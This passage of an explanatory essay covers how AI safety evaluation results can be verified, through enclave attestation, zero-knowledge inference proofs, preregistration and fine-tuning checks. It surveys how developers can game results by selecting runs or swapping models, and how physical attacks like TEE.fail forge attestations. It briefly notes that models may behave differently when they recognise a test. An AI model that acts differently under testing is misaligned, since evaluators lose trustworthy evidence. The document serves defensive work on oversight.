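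This stage gives customers evidence that the audited model is the one they're using, which the developer's signature in the sample report can't do. It also requires far more from the developer, who must use an enclave for every reply to every customer rather than just for the afternoon of an audit. Any change to the weights also changes the hash, so a developer that updates its model every two weeks would need a new audit each time. I expect developers to offer this first to a few customers with strict requirements, such as banks or government agencies.

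### What the prototype cost and what GPUs have changed

Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks (MMLU, ToxicChat and a summarisation test) on the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They also ran the benchmarks without an enclave, on ordinary processors and on a GPU.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
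| Enclave, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No enclave, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| No enclave, eight cores for the same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| No enclave, one NVIDIA L40S GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper reports that the prototype costs 21.7 times as much as running the model on a GPU, which appears to be a mistake. Dividing the enclave's price by the GPU's gives about 48, while 21.7 matches the ratio for the ordinary four-core run.

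Running the model in the enclave was only about 10% slower than running it on the same number of cores without one. It cost twice as much, mainly because the enclave needed a larger machine. Nearly all of the remaining difference from the GPU comes from using CPUs. Cost isn't a serious obstacle, since a 500-prompt test at 500 tokens per prompt would cost $14.50 in the enclave, compared with 30 cents on the GPU. But the test would take about 38 hours instead of 21 minutes, and a much larger model wouldn't fit in the enclave.

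Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version with protected GPUs could reduce the overhead to about five times the cost of ordinary GPU inference. Later results are much better. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Cai and colleagues that protection on an H100 reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests at a time and by 15.4% with one. The 6.7% slowdown for GLM-5.1, a model nearly a hundred times the size of the Llama in the prototype, is in the same range. GLM-5.1 ran on eight GPUs, whereas Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that protected GPUs couldn't yet work together.

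This makes the first stage of the design unnecessary for many models, since an eight-billion-parameter model fits on one protected GPU without compression. It also makes the third stage more realistic, because a developer may accept a few percent of overhead on every reply but not a hundredfold slowdown. There is still no public example, because the Gemini pilot ended without a published score.

### An auditor's signature

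The simplest alternative is for the auditor to sign the report. Financial audits have long worked this way, and signing adds almost nothing to the cost of the audit. The auditor can keep the weights, prompts and transcripts confidential, and can also judge things that an enclave cannot, such as whether a borderline answer is dangerous.

The reader has to trust the auditor's honesty and competence. Song dismisses signed receipts for AI replies because the provider that signs them is the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. That is a good objection to a developer's signature on its own results, but a weaker one to an independent auditor's signature, because the auditor can lose its reputation or perhaps be sued. A developer that swaps the model can still fool an honest auditor into signing a false report.

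An auditor's signature and an attestation therefore work best together. The attestation provides evidence of which files ran, which the auditor couldn't see for itself, so the auditor only has to vouch for the quality of the test.

### A second run

Another option is for a second party to repeat the test. If two evaluators with no connection to each other get the same result, a reader only has to believe that at least one of them is honest. (Rival states might want this even if they both have enclaves.)

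Having another organisation repeat the evaluation requires at least one more full run. Secrecy is the bigger problem, because that organisation also needs access to the weights and the prompts. If the model is closed, this makes its weights harder to protect.

Comparing the two results is also hard because two honest runs may produce different transcripts, even with all randomness turned off. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable* that a model's calculations depend on the GPU software, how many requests run together, and the order in which the chip adds up numbers. These factors cause tiny numerical differences that can change a word, and one changed word affects every word after it. The evaluators could compare just the scores instead, but a cheat could easily change a few answers without shifting the score beyond its normal variation.

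Researchers have found ways to make the comparison tighter, several of which Song describes:

- TOPLOC saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal values, 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The second party runs the text through the model once and checks whether its own values are close enough.
- DiFR uses the same random seed on both sides, or compares compressed activations, and can detect with high accuracy that a provider has secretly compressed its model to 4 bits.
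- Verde makes the calculations exactly reproducible, so that one honest party among several is enough to expose an error. This slows the model on a single GPU by 58% to 98%.

The first two methods require the checker to have the weights, so members of the public can't use them on a closed model.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit in enclaves from different manufacturers instead, so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. If two manufacturers' enclaves each have a 5% chance of being broken, independently of each other, there is a 0.25% chance that an attacker could forge both results, which requires both enclaves to be broken, but a nearly 10% chance that an attacker could steal the weights, which requires only one. This approach is therefore more attractive for tests of open models, which have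 no secret weights to lose.

### Proving the result mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove to readers that it did a computation correctly without revealing its secret inputs. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zk-SNARKs* (South et al., 2024) applies this to evaluations, using a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check. The developer keeps its weights private, commits to them, and proves that a model with those weights achieved a stated score on a public test set. The reader doesn't have to trust the hardware, the host or the auditor.

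It may seem odd that anyone could check a calculation without repeating it. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and there is a classic shortcut for checking this. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 8,192 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication the ordinary way takes about 550 billion small multiplications. Instead, the checker picks a random column of 8,192 numbers, r, and tests whether

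A(Br) = Cr.

This takes about 200 million multiplications, well under a thousandth as many. If C is wrong and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, the test misses the error with a probability of at most 1/p. For the prime in Solberg's system, that is less than one in two billion.

In this simple version, the checker sees all three matrices. A zero-knowledge system hides them behind commitments and masks the values it reveals with random numbers. It also replaces the checker's random choices with hashes of the developer's commitments. This prevents the developer from choosing convenient values, and no checker has to be online to ask questions.

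These methods need whole numbers, but language models normally run on rounded decimals, so the developer has to convert the model to whole numbers and make the proof about the converted version. Making the proof also takes far more computation than running the model, which until recently ruled out large models. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered them computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters.

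Two systems published in November 2026 have overtaken that judgement. The table compares them with some earlier ones.

| System | Model | Reported speed | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds per inference | Yes |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | About 22 seconds per inference | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | About 110 tokens per second | Yes |
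| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |

The zkLLM timing comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The zkLLM paper also reports generating a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, used a much smaller model a year after zkLLM, so progress has not been steady.

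Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November. Llama 4 Maverick uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, which makes its inference much easier to prove than its size suggests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a single H100 can make the proofs. The developer first spends 39 minutes committing to the weights, and this commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary computer with 24 threads. Making the proofs takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing the same text normally.

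FlashProve would take about nine seconds to prove 1,000 tokens. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove as many tokens from the same model, according to Anthropic's technical report, as cited in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Another company, Attestable, reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on a different model but hasn't published its code. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable labels its benchmarks as alpha results.

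Solberg gives the lowest published price of these systems, at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about $1.56 per 100,000. FlashProve may be cheaper. At 110 tokens per second, it would take about 15 minutes to process 100,000 tokens, which would cost 76 cents if an H100 rents for $3 an hour. Both figures are below the $5.80 for the 2025 enclave prototype, which ran a much smaller model, although they may count tokens differently. Cost is no longer a good reason to rule out proofs for a modest benchmark. With Sable, 500 prompts of 4,096 tokens would cost $32 and take about 13 hours on one GPU.

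### What the proofs leave out

Sable's price is low, but its use with closed models is seriously restricted because each proof reveals a little about the model's internal values. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to reveal the weights. Ten runs of a 2,000-prompt test, with one proof per prompt, would reach that number. Solberg therefore recommends the current system for open-weight models and for auditors who can handle large proofs. A proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes, so 500 of them would take up about 70 gigabytes.

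FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and it handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time. This is enough for a multiple-choice question or a short refusal, but not for long reasoning or tests in which a model uses tools for hours. It also assumes that the model always picks the most likely next word.

The whole-number version can also behave differently from the ordinary model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the most likely words of FlashProve's whole-number model, none matched throughout. With Sable, the most likely next word matched the ordinary Qwen2.5 model's at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the drop in scores on MMLU and a school mathematics test was small, at most 1.7 points, but a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests might change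 by a different amount. The safest course is to evaluate the whole-number version and serve that same version to customers.

Even a flawless proof depends on software. Anthropic proved properties of the FlashProve protocol in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs. But Help Net Security reports that the team doesn't guarantee that its paper, Lean protocol and running code match. FlashProve is an unmaintained research prototype, according to Ticong, and Anthropic has announced no plans to use it in its commercial services.

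Keeping test prompts secret is a more basic problem. The developer has to run the model on the prompts to make a proof, so it sees them. Readers who check FlashProve's proofs also need the prompts and the replies. The proof hides the weights but not the prompts, so it doesn't help an evaluator in MLCommons's position.

Some researchers save time by proving only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a sampling check that takes about 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM, but each proof includes some of the model's weights. Song's system hides the weights and checks random pieces of the computation. With its default settings, a developer could skip just under half of the work without breaking the rules, though stricter settings are available that require more computation. The system is meant to catch companies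 that swap in a cheaper model. An evaluation needs a stricter check, because the sample report's 2.05% is based on only 41 answers.

For evaluations, a better way to reduce the work is probably to prove only some answers, but completely. The developer commits to all 2,000 answers, and an inspector then picks 100 at random and asks for full proofs. This takes a twentieth of the work of proving all 2,000. If the developer has replaced 41 harmful answers with harmless ones, the inspector has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the replacements.

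### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | Whom the reader must trust | What stays secret | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave attestation | The hardware maker and whoever checked the code | Weights and prompts | About 3% to 15% of throughput on an H100, plus the setup |
| Auditor's signature | The auditor, and the developer if it chose which model to show | Whatever the auditor agrees to keep secret | Almost nothing |
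| Second run | At least one of the two evaluators | Less, since another party handles the secrets | At least one more full run |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The cryptography and the checking software | Weights, but not prompts from the developer | 72 to 94 times the GPU time with FlashProve |

For a secret test on a closed model, only the enclave protects both sides' secrets without requiring them to trust a third party. If the model is closed but the test is public, a zero-knowledge proof offers the strongest evidence, provided the test is short and the developer is willing to serve the whole-number version of the model. An auditor's signature is worth having in either case because it takes so little effort.

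It should also be possible to make the proof inside an enclave, which would keep the prompts from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. The proof would show that the score was correct. Someone who later broke the hardware might learn the secrets, but still couldn't produce a valid proof of a false score. Both FlashProve and Sable need only one GPU, so the equipment is close to what the Gemini pilot used. The proof would also have to cover the grading and hide the prompts from the reader, which FlashProve doesn't do.

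## What a verified result leaves unproved

A reader who checks every hash and signature in the Heron-2 report can be confident that a known program ran one particular set of weights on 2,000 committed prompts and counted 41 harmful answers. A bank deciding whether to use Heron-2 also needs to know that the prompts measure the harms it worries about, that it will receive the same model the evaluator tested, and that nobody held back a worse result. An attestation of one run doesn't support any of these claims.

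Each of these assumptions can fail even when every signature is valid. The prompts might all be in English when the bank's customers write in Spanish. The developer might loosen a safety filter a month after the test. The 41 harmful answers might be the lowest count from dozens of attempts. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether an evaluation's conclusions generalise, or whether someone softened or withheld negative findings.

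### The best of 27 genuine runs

Suppose a developer trains 27 variants of a model, each with a true score of 50%, and tests each one on 500 independent questions. Luck alone spreads the scores around 50% with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 500) ≈ 2.24 percentage points.

The highest of 27 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. The developer can therefore expect its best variant to score about 54.5%, which is 4.5 points above its true score of 50%, even though every run is genuine and an enclave could attest all 27. Error bars don't help much, because a 95% interval around 54.5% runs from 50.1% to 58.9%, so a careful reader would wrongly conclude that the model does better than 50%.

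Selection can also turn a failed safety test into a pass. Say a model really gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts and the limit is 4%, as in the Heron-2 report. On a single run of 2,000 prompts, it has about a 2% chance of passing by luck. If the developer tests 27 variants that are all this bad, the chance that at least one passes is a little over 40%.

These figures assume that chance affects each variant's score independently. But variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, which reduces the inflation. If the scores of every pair of variants have a correlation of 0.75, the expected inflation falls by half, to about 2.2 points.

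The number 27 comes from a real case on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants there in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on Arena's separate vision leaderboard. Google had ten. Companies could keep the scores of their private variants secret.

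Singh and colleagues tested how much chance alone could change a score by submitting two identical copies of one model without telling Arena. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who can hide the lower score can benefit from this noise by publishing only the higher one.

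The size of the benefit is less clear. The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, and estimates the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. An 11-point lead over an otherwise equal opponent means winning 51.6% of votes. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own rules. Still, Arena seems to be right about the size, because scores based on thousands of votes contain much less noise to select from than scores based on 500 questions.

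Arena also points out that the inflation disappears as new votes come in. On a fixed benchmark, which has no new votes, an evaluator can get the same effect by testing the chosen variant again on fresh questions. In the example, the variant's expected score would fall back to 50%. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets developers test several private variants, but Arena now marks a score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release.

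Noise on this scale matters because many claimed improvements are small. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that none of 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, an 80-item benchmark, was larger than the smallest difference the benchmark can reliably detect.

### Showing that nothing else happened

An attestation can prove that a particular run took place, but no number of attestations can prove that there were no other runs. To show that, someone has to control something that every run needs.

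In a secret test, the evaluator controls the prompts and can encrypt them. Its key broker can release the decryption key only to an enclave whose code runs the test once and then deletes the prompts, and can number each release. The numbered releases then account for every run on those prompts. The evaluator should keep the count itself or put it in a public log, because an enclave loses its memory when it shuts down.

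When a test is public, the developer has both the weights and the questions, so it can run the test on its own machines as often as it likes. It can also write prompts similar to the evaluator's secret ones and practise on those. A complete record of all tests on a model is therefore probably not achievable, even though every run of one secret test can be recorded.

One remedy is for the parties to register the test in advance by publishing a timestamped plan that names the model, the test, the number of runs and the result that would count as a failure. If the result never appears, outsiders know to ask for it. For example, the team behind *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026) froze and hashed a plan at 14:59 on 3 October 2026 and timestamped every later change. The team also disclosed in the plan that three of the 13 training runs in one set took place before the freeze.

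AI research venues don't require registration, according to *Reproducibility* (2025). *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, calls for a report to state at minimum what evidence would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must state whether the evaluators had registered their interpretation publicly or with a credible third party.

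Someone can cheat by running the test before registering it, so critics argue that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) argues that the low cost is a reason to register, because it no longer discourages people from trying dozens of versions. In its proposed template, researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, which is useful but relies on their honesty.

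*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) uses a stronger method. In March 2026, its team registered a protocol and rules for which future models would count, then tested six models released later. This stops outside researchers from fishing for results, because they can't practise on a model that doesn't exist yet. It doesn't stop a developer, which has access to its own model before anyone else does.

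Numbering every run gives readers a total to compare with the published results. *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) lists 2,114 results, uses 930 as evidence and excludes the other 1,184. Readers learn far more from this than from a paper that mentions only the 930, even if leaving out more than half may look alarming. Singh and colleagues want Arena to go further and ban developers from retracting scores. They also propose a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Testing three variants instead of 27 would reduce the inflation in the example from 4.5 points to 1.9.

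None of these methods can detect unrecorded runs, so some proposals have evaluators return to look for them. In the auditor-in-a-box design, an evaluator gets access to the developer's systems, works out which questions matter, and sets up automatic checks. The evaluator then returns periodically to confirm that the checks still connect to the systems in use and to search for activity they miss.

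NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will have employee-like access at Anthropic. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to companies as part of a business relationship, so its independence is open to question. Even an independent evaluator can't prove that no hidden run exists. But staff who wanted to hide a run would have to conceal it from somebody working alongside them, which is riskier than leaving it out of a report.

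Readers currently have little to compare a result with. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined nearly 50,000 model-benchmark pairs and found that 98.2% had results from only one party. Of the results themselves, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, most often the maximum answer length or the temperature.

### The tested model and the model in use

Meta's Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models, reached second place on Chatbot Arena in April 2025, but users were unimpressed. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason is that Meta had entered a slightly different version "optimized for conversationality". Arena now requires developers that list a model before its release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and removes the listed model if the two differ.

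The tested model and the deployed one can also differ for good reasons. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, assessed two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 with the biological content filters switched off. GPT-5.5 refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4 had, but GPT-5.4 had been tested with filters on. SecureBio therefore drew no clear conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse in deployment.

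Switching off the filters made sense if the aim was to learn what someone could do after getting around them. SecureBio normally requests both a version without safeguards and one as close as possible to the deployed version, and it discloses which it received.

Even if the deployed model exactly matches the tested model on the day of the test, it may change later. The table lists some common changes and whether comparing hashes of the weights would reveal them. A system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

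| Change after the audit | Does the weights hash change? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Update or fine-tuning | Yes | The model stops refusing some harmful requests |
| Compression | Yes | The model makes more mistakes, as the compressed Llama did on MMLU |
| New system prompt | No | The model follows instructions that nobody tested |
| Looser safety filter | No | Harmful answers that the filter used to block reach users |
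| New tools, such as web search | No | The model can do things that the test didn't cover |

A report should include a hash of the whole configuration, because a report that identifies only the weights would still appear to match the system after a change to the system prompt, filters or tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when any of those assumptions stops holding. The Heron-2 report could lapse when the developer changes any part of the configuration, or after six months if nothing changes.

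The test can also degrade, for instance if its prompts leak into training data. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) suggests that evaluators who can't publish how they generated a test should assume it will degrade and name a date after which its scores are no longer comparable.

Customers can't easily detect a model swap from the answers alone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that output-based tests don't reliably detect a compressed model. Comparing word probabilities works much better, but the checker needs a copy of the model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many other methods depend on privileged access or an honest provider.

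This leaves attested serving, where each reply comes from an enclave that has checked the model's hash, as in the last stage of Attestable Audits. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes enclaves as the most robust defence against substitution, if the company agrees to use them and readers can verify the hashes. The enclave should also measure the system prompt and the filters, or the developer could change those and still pass the check. Attested serving does not verify replies from outside the enclave, including those the developer's staff receive.

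### Checking fine-tuning afterwards

A customer who pays to fine-tune Heron-2 on its own records gets new weights that no audit covers, and it can't see whether the provider did the training it paid for. An evaluator who relies on the developer to fine-tune a model for a test has the same problem.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, propose a way to check the training without giving the customer the weights. Their system, AFTUNE, works like this:

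1. The provider publishes the hash of its base model before agreeing to any contract, and the customer hashes its own training data.
2. The provider trains the model on ordinary GPUs and divides the job into a grid of blocks. Each block covers a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive training steps. The provider saves the numbers that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
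3. When the training is over, the customer picks some blocks at random.
4. An enclave on the provider's side loads each chosen block, checks the saved numbers against the hashes, and repeats the calculation. The customer learns only whether the results agree.

Each block's output is the next block's input, so a provider that fakes a block has to make it fit the neighbouring blocks, and the chain leads back to the published base model and the customer's own data. The provider also has to send all the hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will pick. Because the enclave handles only one block at a time, 16 gigabytes of memory was enough for the tests.

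If the provider tampers with k blocks and the customer checks a fraction π of them, the chance of catching it is roughly

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ.

The table gives the chances that Jin and colleagues calculated for Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and 2,048 training examples.

| What the provider does | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half of the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
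| Skips a quarter of the training steps | 5% | 87.3% |
| Replaces every layer at one step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the training data | 10% of the blocks that take in data | 97.8% |
| Alters 10% of the weights at one step | 50% | 50.0% |

AFTUNE is good at catching a provider that saves money by skipping work, because this affects many blocks. It is much weaker against a small, deliberate change. If the change fits inside one block, the customer catches it only by checking that block. Checking half the blocks therefore gives a 50% chance of catching it, which would be far too low for a backdoor.

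A customer can check every block, but this takes much longer than the training. The Llama job has 128 blocks, and each check takes about 48 seconds, so checking them all takes about an hour and 43 minutes of enclave time, compared with 76 seconds for the training. Several enclaves can share the checks, which don't occupy the GPUs.

Recording the evidence slowed fine-tuning by 11% to 36% on the two language models Jin and colleagues tested, which had 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Using the same method to check individual replies slowed inference by 4% to 15%. The fine-tuning figures are in the same range as the slowdown Verma and Drean measured inside a protected GPU server.

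Jin and colleagues consider it impractical to put a whole large model in an enclave, but the much larger GLM-5.1 has since run in one. If the model and its training fit on one protected server, running everything there is simpler than using AFTUNE and, unlike AFTUNE, hides the training data from the provider. AFTUNE makes more sense for training that must span many servers.

Checking replies has another weakness, because the enclave has to allow for small numerical differences between chips. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, this tolerance is wide enough that a provider could alter the model's activations, change an answer and still pass. Working out such a change takes time, which makes it hard to do while a customer waits for a reply, but Jin and colleagues still recommend at least 32-bit numbers. Their inference timings seem to use 16 bits, the default in their experiments,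 so a version that is safe to rely on may be slower than they measured.

A successful check shows that the provider trained the model as agreed. That training can still weaken the model's refusals, even if the training records look harmless, so the new weights need a new safety test.

### Whether the test measures the risk

*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) offers a useful way to judge how much a result can settle. If two models could get identical results when only one of them should be deployed, the result isn't enough to decide whether to deploy a model. For example, two models might each give 41 harmful answers out of 2,000, but one produces insults and the other explains how to make a nerve agent. A sensible buyer would treat them differently, so the Heron-2 report should at least break down its 41 answers by type and severity.

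Grading can also miss the risk. When SecureBio gave GPT-5.5 a task about evading the screening of DNA orders, the model fully or partly refused in 23% of attempts, but even then it typically submitted a partly correct answer. A program that counted every refusal as safe would have overstated the model's safety, and an enclave working correctly would still have signed the count.

Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities need particular care. If a model was still improving at the largest budget of time or computing the evaluator tried, *Benchmark Contamination* recommends reporting the score as a lower bound. Such a result offers little reassurance, because the model could score higher with a larger budget. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

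Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, also told NPR that each step, from one model to a whole system and then to several AI agents working together, adds sources of variation.

Neither Mallen nor Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research nonprofit, concludes from this that evaluations are useless. Mallen thinks there is now strong evidence that current AIs aren't gaming their tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals, and Stosz counts evaluations among the industry's best evidence about safety. This seems right, as long as readers treat a result as evidence about the conditions tested.

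Many evaluators don't get the time to test more conditions. SecureBio agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra model in five business days but received four. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have adopted, says at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, so anyone relying on the scores also needs to know which tests it left out.

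## How the hardware guarantee can fail and what limits the damage

Chipmakers design enclaves to resist someone who controls a machine's software, but not someone who opens the machine. In the autumn of 2025, researchers disclosed cheap physical attacks that defeat the enclaves of Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. Anyone who relies on an attested result therefore needs to know who had physical control of the machine and what they stood to gain.

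### What the host stands to gain

If the evaluator hosts the Heron-2 test on its own server and can forge the server's attestation, it can get the weights. The forged attestation has a valid signature and an approved measurement, so the developer's key broker sends the weight key to what is really an ordinary program.

Breaking the chip defeats custody of the model weights when the evaluator hosts the test. If the developer hosts the test and breaks the same chip, it can run a more cautious model and attest that it was Heron-2, or report 41 harmful answers when there were 141. It can also read the evaluator's prompts, because the evaluator relies on the same kind of attestation before sending them.

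A cloud company that works for neither side could do all of this but has less reason to. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by physically attacking its own data centre. This is plausible for a company that rents machines to thousands of customers, but much less so when the cloud company belongs to the developer, as in the Gemini pilot. The paper treats the data centre as "a disinterested, mutually trusted third party," and Google was not disinterested in a test of its own model.

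Reputation also deters people less if they don't expect to get caught. KU Leuven (2025), the Belgian university whose researchers worked on one of the attacks, warns that the attack leaves no trace and mentions maintenance staff and government surveillance as ways an attacker might reach a server. Governments might also gain access through the cloud company. Goodin (2025) notes in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* that it is unclear whether a subpoena could force a company to attack its own enclaves.

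An evaluator that stole a model would probably never get another client, but a single employee might still take the risk. The equipment costs less than $1,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

### Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Battering RAM, an attack made public in September 2025, requires physical access to the server and a device that the researchers built for $50, according to the trade publication SecurityWeek. On servers with DDR4 memory, the generation before DDR5, it affects AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's SGX, an older technology that protects single programs.

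An attacker can use it to corrupt an enclave's encrypted memory or restore an old copy, according to a statement from the researchers quoted by The Hacker News (2025). In an audit, restoring old memory could reset a counter of test runs and let a developer retake a test it had failed. This is another reason for the evaluator to keep the count itself.

TEE.fail followed on 28 October and works on DDR5 servers, including the newest that Intel and AMD then sold. The attacker needs physical access and control of the operating system, and a host has both. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes a setup built for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

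The researchers extracted the keys used for attestation from Intel machines that counted as fully trusted and up to date. They also extracted a signing key that a program was using inside an AMD enclave. They passed NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into a GPU, by using a report from a different computer while their own workload ran unprotected. Goodin lists the H100, H200, B100 and B200 among the GPUs with this protection. Nine months later, the Gemini pilot ran on Intel's TDX and an H100.

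The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. This is only mildly reassuring, because a forged attestation looks the same as a genuine one.

The makers mainly responded that their products are not guaranteed to stop physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its 4th and 5th generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected and leaves the company's policy unchanged. Both companies had given the same answer about Battering RAM and a similar attack called WireTap, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk, but the TEE.fail attack had just broken TDX.

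A fix would be expensive. Intel's early enclaves could use a stronger method because they encrypted at most 256 megabytes of memory, but server enclaves may need terabytes. An Intel spokesman told Goodin that full protection would significantly raise the cost of owning the machines. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, updating the processor's microcode can't solve the problem on current chips. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix isn't realistic.

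The security veteran HD Moore told Goodin he was surprised that Intel and AMD would exclude physical access "when it's the entire point," but Asad and colleagues argue that the attacks confirm the chipmakers were right to exclude it. The exclusion is defensible when a company rents a server from a cloud provider whose interests don't conflict with its own, but in an audit hosted by the developer or the evaluator, it leaves out one of the attacks that matter most.

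### Why a stolen signing key is worse than leaked memory

Someone who reads one enclave's memory gets whatever that enclave held, such as the Heron-2 weights and the 2,000 prompts. The loss is serious but limited to what passed through that one machine.

Someone who steals an attestation key can vouch for programs that never ran in an enclave. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on private credentials, states that extracting the key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees." Chuang and colleagues were able to sign any attestation data, and Goodin reports that even a computer with another maker's processor could then pass as one with Intel's protection. Every developer whose key broker accepts the stolen key could lose its weights, even if its audit starts months after the theft.

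The AMD key in the TEE.fail experiment was less powerful because it belonged to a program inside one enclave. If an audit program used such a key to sign its results, a thief could forge that program's results. The key alone wouldn't let the thief pass off other machines as AMD enclaves.

False attestations keep working until the maker revokes the key or the verifier stops accepting it. A thief who takes a key in March can also sign a report dated January, so the signature alone doesn't prove that a January report is genuine. A transparency log helps because nobody can secretly add an entry to January's log in March. A report that the parties didn't log at the time is therefore more suspect.

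### Guarded premises

Battering RAM and TEE.fail both require physical access, so locks, cameras and staff screening help protect against them. Goodin describes the physical protections at the largest cloud companies as extremely robust. But he also reports that TEE.fail takes about three minutes, so a guard who checks the room hourly could easily miss it. One version of the equipment fits in a briefcase, and the attacker doesn't need to reconnect it afterwards.

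Guards who work for the host also can't be expected to stop the host from tampering with the server. If the developer hosts the audit, someone who answers to the evaluator should watch the server from its installation until it shuts down. Watching it constantly is impractical for a commercial service but manageable for a five-day audit on one machine. This doesn't rule out tampering before the server arrives, so the parties should also agree on where to buy the server.

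### Proof of a machine's location

A guarded building helps only if the test runs there, and ordinary attestation doesn't reveal where a machine is. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user can't tell whether a server is in "a reputable facility or an attacker's basement."

Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to fill this gap. It combines the processor's attestation with a report from a trusted platform module (TPM), a separate security component that the cloud company has certified. The verifier checks that both reports came from the same machine, so an attacker can't pair a report from a real data centre with a processor at home. The team built DCEA on Google Cloud with Intel's TDX. It doesn't yet work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the support DCEA needs for measuring software that loads after launch.

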